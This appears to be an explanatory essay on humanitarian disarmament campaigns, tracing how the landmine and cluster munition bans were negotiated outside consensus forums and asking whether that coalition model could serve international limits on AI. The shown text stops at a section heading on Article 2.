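# Humanitarian disarmament campaigns as a coalition model for international limits on AI

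## What humanitarian disarmament is and why it left the consensus forums

Humanitarian disarmament is the practice of controlling or banning weapons because of the suffering they cause people, rather than to balance military power between states. It dates from the 1990s, when a coalition of campaign groups and willing governments wrote a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines without the agreement of the United States, Russia or China. Similar coalitions produced treaties banning cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. Campaigners also count the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates arms sales, as humanitarian disarmament. Many of the governments that led this work were middle powers such as Canada, Norway, Austria and Mexico, which have significant diplomatic or economic influence but are not great powers.

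Since 2013 another campaign has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some people who want international limits on advanced AI in general now look to the same precedent, thinking that if the great powers will not negotiate, perhaps other states can begin without them. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on how the earlier coalitions worked.

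### Purpose, process and provisions

The International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a Harvard Law School guide for campaigners, defines the field by its purpose, process and provisions. The purpose is to reduce the harm that weapons do to people and the environment. The process involves campaign groups, survivors and international organisations, who work on the treaty alongside governments. The provisions ban future use of the weapon and require members to deal with the damage it has already done.

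That concern with the past comes from how the weapons work. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Because the victim sets it off, nobody decides at that moment whether the victim is a soldier or a child, and the mine may still work decades after the war. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Nobody can aim the individual bomblets to avoid civilians, and some fail to explode on landing. Children, farmers and returning refugees often set those off later.

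Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who took part in the cluster munitions negotiations, sorts the resulting treaty duties into three groups in *Ending Civilian Suffering* (2013). Members accept an absolute ban on using, producing, transferring and stockpiling the weapon. They must also do remedial work, chiefly clearing contaminated land and assisting victims. Finally, they must cooperate in carrying out these duties, so that a poor country with many mines can ask richer members for help. The cluster munitions treaty gives members eight years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their land, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the yearly survey by the campaign coalition against landmines and cluster munitions. The treaty's definition of a victim includes the families and communities of the dead and injured.

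Arms control between rivals, by contrast, depends on reciprocity. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the number of launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles. Each government accepted the cap because the other did, and each could be expected to drop it if the other built more. A member of the landmine treaty gives up its mines whether or not its neighbour does. A partial treaty, one that legally binds its members while important states stay outside it, makes little sense unless members accept its limits on those terms. This is also a weakness, because a government that comes to fear a neighbour outside the treaty has received no military concession in return for its own restraint. The five European states that left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 all cited national security.

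A total ban does not by itself make a treaty humanitarian. The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) both ban a weapon outright, but Docherty classes them as "security disarmament" because the governments that negotiated them mainly wanted to remove a threat to states. She admits that the categories overlap. The overlap is considerable for the nuclear ban, since a country that fears fallout from a nuclear war between others has a security reason to want the ban. Some humanitarian disarmament treaties also stop short of a ban. The encyclopedia entry *Humanitarian Disarmament and the Era of Disarmament Without Disarmament* treats prohibition and regulation as separate models and puts the Arms Trade Treaty under regulation.

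International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs how armed forces fight, whichever side started the war. Its rule of distinction, which states codified in 1977, requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Disarmament law in the narrow sense deals with making, selling and storing weapons. The landmine treaty covers all of these as well as the use of mines. A state bound only by the rule of distinction could stockpile a million mines, because the rule restricts only how it uses them.

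### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but binds nobody. A government that signs the text declares that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. The state takes on full obligations when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in the national parliament, by lodging its consent with the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's register. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for the landmine, cluster munitions, arms trade and nuclear ban treaties. A state that did not sign in time can join in a single step, called accession.

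The treaty enters into force, or becomes binding on its members, once enough states have ratified it. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any forty states, so no particular state could delay it by not joining.

A state may ratify a treaty years after signing it. The United Nations' register page for the landmine treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, shows that Canada signed and ratified on the same day, 3 December 1997. The Marshall Islands signed a day later but did not ratify until March 2025. Lebanon never signed but acceded on 1 May 2026, and the treaty became binding on it six months later.

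Leaving the treaty also takes six months. Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December, together with Latvia and Lithuania. Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) describes these as the most withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Under the treaty, a state at war remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025, citing the general law of treaties, according to the convention's page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The International Human Rights Clinic calls the suspension unlawful.

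### Three forums and the veto

Governments that wanted to ban landmines already had places to negotiate. One was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework treaty with separate protocols that each cover one kind of weapon, such as mines and booby traps or incendiary weapons. Another was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where 65 states negotiate treaties meant for the whole world. Both are consensus forums, in which any member state can block a decision. In the UN General Assembly, each member has one vote, and most resolutions need a majority, while important ones need two-thirds. But its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations and create no legal duty to disarm.

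Consensus means that a proposal passes if no state objects. This is milder than unanimity, since a government with doubts can keep quiet, but it still gives every state an effective veto. A state can block a finished text, or prevent one from being negotiated by refusing to agree to an agenda or a negotiating mandate. The International Human Rights Clinic reports that Russia used the rule this way in the CCW, blocking progress towards a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and even discussion of the protocol on incendiary weapons. The clinic calls this an abuse of the rule, though one could argue that Russia used it as intended.

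The veto shapes the text even when nobody uses it, because negotiators who know that one state can block an agreement will write something that state can accept. In 1996 the CCW's members amended their protocol on mines to strengthen it. The new version restricted mines but did not ban them, and Docherty records that campaigners and many governments were dissatisfied.

Consensus still has advantages. A government with a veto has a reason to take part and some assurance that the outcome will be tolerable. The Conference on Disarmament began formal negotiations on chemical weapons in 1984, and states adopted the convention in 1993. The process was slow and took the end of the Cold War to complete, but both the United States and Russia joined. The CCW's members also agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995. Consensus forums seem to struggle when at least one well-armed state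 wants to keep the weapon.

Moving a treaty from a consensus forum to the General Assembly avoids a single state's veto only if the treaty's own terms don't create another. In 1996 India blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests in the Conference on Disarmament. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The treaty has still not entered into force, because it must first be ratified by 44 named states, including India.

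The Assembly can also return a question to the forum where it stalled. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask the CCW's members to finish their discussions on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the members met in November 2026 but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States and Russia were opposed.

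### The four parts of the model

After the disappointment of 1996, the landmine coalition left the CCW and wrote its own treaty in what became known as the Ottawa Process. *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making* (2005), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the result to an unprecedented partnership between governments and outside organisations. Docherty argues that the cluster munitions treaty, which 107 states adopted in 2008, proved that this success was not a fluke. The coalitions had four features in common.

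Humanitarian disarmament starts with a campaign that makes one demand. The landmine campaigners asked for a ban on all antipersonnel mines, and the nuclear campaigners for a ban on nuclear weapons. A single demand lets groups in dozens of countries ask their own governments for the same thing. It also leaves diplomats little to trade away, because a treaty exempting mines that switch themselves off is plainly no longer a ban.

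Campaigners cannot call a diplomatic conference or sign the treaty it produces, so they need a core group, the small set of governments that starts and steers the negotiations with them. These governments host the meetings, circulate the drafts and choose who chairs. Canada led on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, and the International Human Rights Clinic still advises campaigners to appeal to both countries because of that record.

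The core group's most consequential choice is the forum. In a breakaway process, governments move the negotiations to a new setting where holdouts cannot block the result. Holdouts are states that refuse to join although their conduct matters to the treaty's purpose. The core group may convene its own conference, as with landmines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly may set one up by vote, as with the nuclear ban. Delegates may seldom need to vote, but being able to do so changes the bargaining, because a government can no longer stop the treaty by threatening to walk out. However, a government that does walk out is not bound by the treaty.

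The fourth part of the model is pressure on states that remain outside the treaty once it exists. Some of it is plain diplomacy, in which members ask others to accede. The more ambitious hope rests on stigma, the reputational cost of having or using a banned weapon, which may affect even states that never joined. This works only if governments care how they look. Isabelle Jones of the campaign Stop Killer Robots told the clinic's researchers that states still see an interest in being perceived as preventing human suffering. She may be right, but the researchers interviewed fourteen campaigners and no officials from holdout governments, so the guide is better evidence of what campaigners rely on than of how those governments think.

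A campaign can have some of these parts without the others. The campaign on autonomous weapons has a demand and 164 votes in the General Assembly, but it does not have a treaty negotiation in a forum without a veto.

### Who belongs to the four treaties

Published membership counts often disagree, usually because of how or when states are counted. The United Nations register page that lists 166 parties to the landmine treaty still includes the five departing states and does not yet include Lebanon. Removing the five and adding Lebanon gives 162, the figure in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearance charity MAG. For cluster munitions, a fact sheet from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) lists 112 members, 12 states that have signed without ratifying, and one withdrawal, by Lithuania in March 2025. Campaigners sometimes quote a figure of 124, which adds the signatories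 to the members.

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Members at the end of 2026 | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (Mine Ban Treaty) | 1997 | 1999 | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions (Convention on Cluster Munitions) | 2008 | 2010 | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine |
| Arms trade (Arms Trade Treaty) | 2013 | 2014 | more than 110 (2025 count) | United States (signed, never ratified), Russia, India |
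| Nuclear ban (Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons) | 2017 | 2021 | more than 70 (2025 count) | all nine nuclear-armed states, all NATO members |

The United States and Russia belong to none of the four treaties. China belongs only to the Arms Trade Treaty, which it joined in 2020. The nuclear treaty is the only one of the bans that no state possessing the prohibited weapons has joined, whereas dozens of members of the landmine treaty had mines to destroy.

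## Negotiating without the holdouts: the landmine ban

A government that dislikes a proposed treaty can try to stop it at three points: when other states seek a mandate to negotiate, when they adopt the text, and when the treaty is due to enter into force. In a breakaway process, such as the Ottawa Process that produced the landmine treaty in 1997, no single state has a veto at any of these points. Canada needed nobody's permission to call the talks, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, and ratification by any forty states would bring the treaty into force.

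*An Agenda for Action* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) attributes the success of negotiations outside consensus forums to a common purpose, decisions by vote, a deadline, and the inclusion of campaigners and affected states. Only voting is part of the definition of such negotiations, since governments could leave a consensus forum and still negotiate for ten years. The other features help explain why the landmine talks moved so fast, from a first draft in late 1996 to an agreed text the following September.

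### From a campaign to an invitation

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. The Nobel Prize website's page *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* lists two human rights groups (Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights), two aid organisations (Medico International and Handicap International), a mine-clearance group (Mines Advisory Group) and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They wanted a ban and more money for mine clearance and victims. The campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams, writes in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that it had no central office. Members chose their own methods and, in the early years, kept in touch mainly by fax and telephone. By mid-1997 the campaign had more than 1,000 member organisations in 54 countries, according to the journalist Jim Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*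 (1997).

The CCW's members agreed a mines protocol in May 1996 that had two weaknesses that mattered later. It defined an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so a government could claim a mine had another primary purpose. It also left "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, almost unrestricted. Wurst counts only four states that backed a total ban in the negotiations. Yet Maslen and Herby (1998), who both served in the Red Cross delegation at the later Oslo talks, report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that more than forty supported one by the time the conference closed. Presumably many governments saw no point in pressing for a ban where others could veto it.

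That spring the campaign had asked pro-ban governments to start meeting as a group. Williams recalls that the first meetings felt tentative and that some campaigners feared the governments would hijack the process. At the third meeting, on the day the CCW conference ended, Canada offered to host a strategy conference in October.

Fifty states participated fully in that conference, including the United States, Britain and France. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Hardly any delegates had expected this, and Williams writes that even the truly pro-ban states were "horrified".

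She and Axworthy later appeared together before a Canadian parliamentary committee, where she said that Canada had been willing to sign with one other country or with ten (House of Commons of Canada, *FAIT Committee Meeting*, 1997). That willingness gave the invitation much of its force, because other states could gain little leverage by threatening to stay away. The deadline also put pressure on friendly governments, which had declared their support for a ban and now had fourteen months to show that they meant it.

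### Drafting the treaty

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks, borrowing from the CCW protocol and the chemical weapons convention. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to 0, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and delegates from 121 countries met in Bonn in April to discuss verification. Austria revised the text throughout the talks, so delegates commented on one document instead of bargaining over rival ones. In Brussels in June, 97 states signed a declaration that sent the third Austrian draft to a final conference in Oslo.

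The central promise changed little after the second draft. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They may keep a small number for training in mine clearance. Other provisions changed considerably, as Maslen and Herby record.

| Provision | First Austrian draft (1996) | Treaty adopted in September 1997 |
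|---|---|---|
| Definition of the mine | "Primarily designed" to be exploded by a person | "Designed" to be exploded by a person |
| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with a possible one-year deferral | Four years |
| Clearing mined land | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Ten years, with extensions of up to ten years at a time |
| Leaving the treaty | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice, with a delay if the state is then at war |
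| Reservations (opting out of particular clauses) | None | None |

The negotiators gave governments more time to get rid of their mines but no right to keep them for fighting. Britain, for example, had the Falkland Islands in mind when it asked for an exception for land of little economic value where mines threatened few civilians. The treaty has no such exception, though a member that has difficulty clearing its mines can ask the others for more time.

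Verification divided the governments that wanted a ban. Germany sought something close to the inspections in arms control treaties, while Mexico at first opposed any verification. Under the compromise, members report every year on their stocks and minefields, and a majority of them can send a fact-finding mission to a member under suspicion. One Western negotiator told Wurst that this might be enough because a few hundred hidden mines would barely change the overall humanitarian situation, whereas a single secret nuclear test would badly damage a test ban. That reasoning is sound for a treaty about civilian suffering, but less so for a government worried about the mines across its border. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, Velin's (1997) detailed report from Oslo, records a senior diplomat's complaint that such a loose system set a bad precedent and amounted to telling Russia, China and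 India to go away.

### The rules at Oslo

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997. Only states that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could participate fully and vote. Velin lists 90 such states and another 32 that attended as observers. The condition kept governments that openly rejected a ban from voting, but it did not guarantee agreement among the rest. Japan, Kuwait and Venezuela were full participants and left Oslo without promising to sign. So did the United States, which had not endorsed the declaration in June.

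If delegates could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority would decide. The organisers took this rule from the conference that wrote the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war. Delegates never used it. Instead, Jacob Selebi, the South African diplomat who chaired the negotiations, judged what most of them supported and moved on.

The two-thirds rule still mattered because delegations could work out how a vote would go. If all 90 participants voted, a change to the Austrian draft needed 60 votes, so any 31 states could defeat it. African states made up about a third of the participants, and Velin reports that they held together against concessions to the United States. The rule protected a strong text because the conference began with one. If the conference had begun with a weak draft or none, the same rule would have let a minority keep strong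 provisions out.

Campaigners had observer status, which let them speak and lobby in the room but not vote. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each also put a campaigner on their national delegation, and a few of these campaigners negotiated the article on aid to mined countries for their governments. Williams believes that campaigners' presence alone made it harder to trade the ban away. An American negotiator seems to have agreed that it had this effect, but not that the effect was good, and reportedly called the talks "a free for all".

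### What the United States asked for

For most of 1997 the Clinton administration had argued that the Conference on Disarmament was the right place to negotiate. But on 18 August it announced that it would join the Oslo talks, and Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, reported that it would propose amendments. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, lists five amendments that the delegation insisted on as a package, covering Korea, mixed mine systems, a nine-year delay, withdrawal and reservations.

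The Korean exception would have applied to forces serving under a UN command that had concluded an armistice. The United States had 37,000 troops in South Korea, facing a North Korean army of a million. President Clinton argued that mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements came, and that they endangered no civilians because nobody lived in the demilitarised zone. Other delegations discussed this at length and refused. They objected less to the Korean case than to exceptions in general. Venezuela wanted to keep the right to lay mines when its security was seriously threatened, and Maslen and Herby report that delegates roundly rejected this because they thought such an exception would undermine the whole treaty. If the treaty had made an exception for Korea, other governments with a dangerous border could fairly have claimed one too.

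The argument over mixed systems was more technical. Soldiers clear anti-tank mines by lifting them by hand, so armies often fit the mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with them. The draft allowed such devices. American mixed systems instead protected anti-tank mines by scattering small antipersonnel mines around them, so the United States asked the conference to define an anti-handling device as one attached to the mine "or near" it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, those two words would have allowed three American weapon systems to stay in use. One negotiator told Velin the proposal was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Delegates also objected that nobody could say how close a device had to be to count as "near".

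Clinton complained, with some justification, that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems and banned his own. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, a leader of the campaign, admitted to the Canadian committee that an anti-tank mine with a sensitive anti-handling device can work just like an antipersonnel mine. Wurst adds that many governments would have dropped out if the treaty had banned anti-tank mines. So the exemption reflected what participating armies wanted to keep as well as what was safe for civilians. However, a device that reacts when someone disturbs an anti-tank mine is different from a separate mine that explodes under anyone who walks past.

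During the conference the Americans gave up the Korean exception and asked instead for nine years before certain provisions applied to them. This matched the Pentagon's plan to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. The Spokesman-Review newspaper calculated that nine years on top of the treaty's ten-year phase-out could postpone full compliance by as much as 19 years. The request for a delay probably came closer to success than any other American demand. The Canadian prime minister telephoned Clinton late one night to explore a deal in which the United States would drop its other demands in return for the delay. The campaign and the strictest governments denounced the idea. Delegates considered a transition period open to every state, but Maslen and Herby record that the United States found the proposed version insufficient, and the discussion ended.

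The United States also wanted to be able to leave the treaty if it came under attack. Several governments opposed any right of withdrawal because a ban on a weapon matters most in wartime. As a compromise, the final clause delays withdrawal for a state at war. If the treaty had allowed reservations, a state could have opted out of particular clauses and written its own Korean exception on the day it joined. Several other states tried to weaken or delete the article forbidding reservations, but failed.

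On 16 September the American delegation asked for another 24 hours to find support. The next day its head, Eric Newsom, announced that he had found none (RFE/RL 1997), and delegates approved the draft. They formally adopted the treaty on 18 September.

### What the refusal cost and gained

The obvious drawback was that the United States stayed out, with some 14 million mines in its stocks. Clinton promised separately that U.S. forces would stop using antipersonnel mines everywhere but Korea by 2003 and would have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. But a government can change such a promise without consulting anyone. Human Rights Watch (2000) reported that the 2003 target no longer covered mixed systems and that the Pentagon had attached conditions to the 2006 target.

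A weaker text might have won one important signature, that of the United States. It would not have won over Russia or China, since delegates at Oslo told Velin that both would reject any clear ban, however much the conference conceded to Washington. The United States might also have signed the treaty without ratifying it, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

The conference refused to write in exceptions that later members might also want, and it seems to have lost few signatures as a result. Japan had wanted a grace period, and Williams told the Canadian committee that Japan's delegates at Oslo had repeated the American position almost word for word. Australia had supported more flexibility and called the treaty a possible "permanent partial solution". By early November both had decided to support the treaty. They would presumably have signed a weaker one too, so their support shows only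 that the refusal did not drive them away.

In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, though Maslen and Herby count 121. Only 89 had adopted the text in September. Goose, in a 2011 speech published by Human Rights Watch, credits much of the increase to the Nobel Peace Prize, which the campaign and Williams won three weeks after Oslo. The prize certainly gave the campaign better access to governments, and Goose recalls meeting ministers where he had once met junior diplomats. But Canada was lobbying hard in the same weeks, and Axworthy told the committee that about six countries had committed themselves at a single Commonwealth summit. Some of the observers at Oslo had already been close to signing.

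### How France and Britain came over

The American delegation might have found more support if France and Britain had still been on its side. Both had preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament. Britain's Conservative government had banned mine exports but left itself free to keep some stocks and import smart mines. According to Goose, it had also reclassified one antipersonnel model as "a runway denial mine". Labour won the May 1997 election and within three weeks suspended operational use of the mines. It also promised to destroy all stocks by 2005, or sooner if a treaty took effect.

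In France the pressure came largely from Handicap International, which drew public attention to civilians maimed by mines. Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, citing earlier research by David Long and Laird Hindle, concludes that this campaign forced Paris to back the Ottawa Process. "Forced" may be too strong, because France also changed government in June 1997. In both France and Britain, the campaign had made a ban popular, and an election then brought in ministers with no old policy to defend. Both governments still had reservations at Oslo, where France wanted the treaty to mention the Conference on Disarmament and Britain resisted preamble wording that implied mines were indiscriminate by nature.

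Public attention also helped. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and Britain's foreign secretary gave her part of the credit for the treaty.

The campaign gave governments information that their defence ministries lacked or did not publish. Its members worked in mined countries, and Kamnerdrat describes how field data from Cambodia, where most of the casualties were civilians, helped turn a question of military need into one of public health. The campaign also wrote a model treaty, and Austria used parts of it. None of the three Austrian drafts contained measures to help survivors, according to *Adoption of the Convention*, a page by the treaty's secretariat. The Red Cross asked for such measures, and the campaign proposed the wording on helping survivors back into social and economic life. The campaign did not get everything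 it wanted, and Goose regretted that the treaty did not explicitly mention rebel groups and set no firm number for mines kept for training.

Domestic pressure had its limits too. In the United States, the campaign had the support of the public and much of Congress. In the House, 164 members asked Clinton to endorse the Ottawa Process, and a Senate bill against new deployments of mines, with an exception for Korea, had 57 cosponsors. But the Pentagon was opposed, and Clinton sided with it.

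### Did the treaty only gather states that did not need mines?

Sceptics argued at the time that the process had attracted the countries that could easily accept a ban. By the Arms Control Association's count, nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no landmine problem. American officials pointed out that more than half of the Conference on Disarmament's 61 members had not committed themselves, and that these countries accounted for at least half of the world's "historical activity" with mines. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, said that a treaty without the major producers would be "senseless".

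The three-quarters figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It refers to mines in the ground, and a country with none in the ground can still make or stockpile them. Britain, France, Italy and South Africa had all produced mines. Ukraine had the fourth-largest stockpile in the world when it signed in 1999, according to Human Rights Watch. The heavily mined signatories were also a significant part of the problem, and included Angola, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique. African governments with mines on their own territory did more than anyone to keep exceptions out of the text. But signing did not always change a government's conduct, and Angola kept using mines extensively in its civil war after it signed.

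A stronger sceptical argument is that states expecting to fight a land war stayed out, among them India, Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and both Koreas. Many of the richer signatories could give up their mines while the United States, a stronger ally, kept its own. Greece and Turkey are the best counterexample. They had mined their common border, and delegates at Oslo did not expect Turkey to sign unless Greece did, yet both became members in 2003. However, all five states that left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 border Russia. The sceptics seem right that few governments will give up mines while they fear invasion, but they seem to be mistaken in claiming that all the other states had nothing to give up.

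Goose gave the Canadian committee a different reply, which accepted that some producers would never join. He said that if China kept its mines in warehouses for a possible war with Russia or Vietnam, they would not cause a humanitarian disaster like those its exports had caused in Angola and Mozambique. Fifty-five countries had produced antipersonnel mines at some point, and he would count it a great success if only five still did and none exported them.

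## Deciding exactly what is banned: the cluster munitions convention

The landmine negotiators could define their weapon by what sets it off. Cluster munitions are harder to define because they have little in common except the smaller explosives they carry. Some scatter hundreds of unguided bomblets over a field, and others release two that each search for a tank. By 2006 many governments accepted that the older types harmed civilians. But they also owned newer ones whose makers promised that fewer than one bomblet in a hundred would be left unexploded on the ground. Any ban had to distinguish the older types from the newer ones, and every government with a stockpile had a reason to want its own weapons to stay legal.

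### From Lebanon to the Oslo Process

Israel and Hezbollah fought for 34 days in the summer of 2006. The UN's mine action centre in southern Lebanon estimated that around four million bomblets were fired there. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) calculates from the centre's figures that perhaps a million failed to explode.

The CCW's experts met in Geneva soon after the ceasefire. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the treaty by a UN researcher who attended many of the talks, describes a lunchtime event held there by the Cluster Munition Coalition. The coalition was an alliance of campaign groups formed in 2003, and it included several veterans of the landmine campaign. Chris Clark, who ran the UN centre, showed delegates slides of bomblets in village squares, in trees and inside homes. New Zealand's government was among those that changed their minds that autumn. One of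 its ministers had just taken charge of both defence and disarmament, and he was also getting reports from New Zealand's bomb disposal troops in Lebanon.

In November six states asked the CCW's review conference to negotiate a binding agreement. Britain worked with the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and France to put together a weaker proposal for another year of discussion. Only the weaker proposal could pass by consensus. Norway had expected this and had kept its name off the six-state proposal to avoid tying itself to the CCW. On the second-to-last day its foreign minister announced a separate conference in Oslo.

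This began the Oslo Process, the breakaway negotiations that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In February 2007, 46 states agreed in Oslo to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but they did not decide which munitions those were. Norway's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause such harm, but the declaration dropped the word. Borrie reports that this worried Britain and others because it left room for a ban on all cluster munitions.

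The phrase "unacceptable harm" defined the weapon by its effects on people and left its design for later. Germany, which had its own list of exceptions in mind, could therefore sign the same text as governments that wanted none. Only Japan, Poland and Romania did not sign. But an official cannot tell by inspecting a shell whether it causes "unacceptable harm", so the negotiators would eventually have to define the banned weapons by features that someone could check.

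Norway ran the process with a core group of Austria, Ireland, the Holy See, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. The group's members disagreed about what to ban, and Borrie compares them to an organising bureau. They also controlled the drafts. Human Rights Watch notes that they avoided the usual UN practice of printing every rival wording in brackets, which keeps the weakest options under consideration. Unlike the landmine coalition, they faced a competing process, because the CCW kept meeting and the United States later promoted a rival protocol there.

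### Who had to prove what

In the CCW, governments had treated cluster munitions as acceptable until someone showed otherwise. This put campaigners at a disadvantage, because the armies that fired the weapons held most of the data. Article 36's *Out of Balance* (2011) criticises Britain for gathering no field data on the weapons' humanitarian impact while dismissing other organisations' evidence as unproven.

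A treaty that banned only a list of bad types would have kept this arrangement, because any weapon that nobody had yet proved harmful would have stayed legal. The Coalition's coordinator, Thomas Nash, and Richard Moyes of the British group Landmine Action wanted instead to define all cluster munitions and ban them first, then consider exclusions. In October 2007 Nash wrote to each member of the core group to argue for this. He warned that splitting the category would strengthen governments that believed in "good and bad variants".

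The core group's next draft, for a conference in Vienna that December, followed this order. The previous draft had banned a "prohibited cluster munition", which suggested that other kinds would remain legal. The Vienna draft banned cluster munitions outright and defined them broadly. The words "It does not mean the following" appeared below the definition, followed by three blank lines. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to persuade the others to add an exception there.

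About fifteen states, known as the Like-minded, objected. They included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and most hoped to keep some of their newer weapons. In Vienna several of them proposed accuracy and reliability as the test for what to ban, citing the Red Cross's call for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The Red Cross delegation replied that the words described nearly all existing cluster munitions and were not meant as criteria for exempting some.

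The Like-minded also complained that many of the 138 states at Vienna owned no cluster munitions and would give up nothing. That was true of most of them, but Lebanon and Laos had to live with the duds, so their interest was at least as direct as the owners'. A better objection is that the new rule went beyond existing law. EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Cluster Munitions*, a training course, concedes that an army could arguably use these weapons legally in some circumstances. The coalition chose to put the risk of error on the weapons' owners, though the laws of war did not require this.

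In Wellington in February 2008, the Like-minded states tried to get their exceptions into the draft, but the core group attached them in a separate compendium. According to the *Final Document* (2008) of the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, only states that had endorsed the Wellington declaration could take part fully in the final talks in Dublin, which started from the unamended draft. The rules again allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the Like-minded states were too few to block one on their own.

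### Testing the best bomblet

The case for exceptions depended mostly on the Israeli M85, an artillery-fired bomblet with a second device that is supposed to destroy it after a short delay if it does not explode on landing. Makers and owners usually claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent. When British forces fired 102,802 of them in Iraq in 2003, commanders assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked around Basra remembered finding two to four duds for each shell of 49 bomblets, which would be a failure rate of 4 to 8 per cent, but nobody had kept systematic records.

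Lebanon offered a better test. King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum was a Norwegian defence scientist, and Østern worked for the charity Norwegian People's Aid. They identified 19 places where M85s had landed and studied six in detail. Israel had not released its firing records, so they worked from the duds and other traces of each strike. At one site, at least 20 duds lay within a 50-by-50-metre area. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, about 40 shells would have had to hit the same spot to leave that many duds, and they found no sign of that on the ground.

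The researchers obtained firm figures of at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent at three sites. They left out shells that had failed to open properly, so their figures were lower than the contamination that clearance teams faced. The weapon had also been used in favourable conditions, with professional crews firing well-kept ammunition mostly onto hard ground.

The self-destruct device, a backup to the main fuze, failed because it works only on a bomblet that has armed. A bomblet must arm itself as it falls, helped by the spin of the shell, but many of the duds had been damaged as they left the shell or had collided with other bomblets, and so had never armed. Tests largely missed this problem. They also tended to use hard ground, where the main fuze worked well and the backup was rarely needed. When asked why Norway did not test in more realistic conditions, Dullum replied that the country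 would then have its own unexploded bomblets to clear.

The study's sites came from a list of places where people had already reported duds, so 10 per cent may overstate the average failure rate for all the M85s fired in Lebanon. At another site a clearance charity estimated only 1.5 to 3 per cent, though it thought a fuller search would find more. The M85 also failed less often than the older American bomblets. But the governments defending it had promised a failure rate below 1 per cent, and the study showed that they could not rely on that. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the research, which might suggest bias towards a ban, but Norway also had a stake in the opposite result. An annex to *M85* puts the country's stockpile at 53,000 cluster shells, or 40 per cent of its artillery ammunition, and some of those shells carried M85s.

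Some makers preferred to count only the duds that had armed. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* gives an example in which 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, a failure rate of 7 per cent. If only 35 of those are armed, the "dangerous dud rate" is 0.7 per cent. The other 315 still contain explosive, and King and colleagues found that rough handling could arm an M85 bomblet and set it off.

Even a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon, because these weapons contain so many bomblets. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which reissued the study after Lithuania's withdrawal from the treaty, says no bomblet can achieve that rate in combat.

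Borrie thinks the study settled the argument over the burden of proof when it was presented in Vienna. Britain, Switzerland and Slovakia still defended self-destructing bomblets in Wellington, but fewer delegates believed them.

### The five conditions in Article 2

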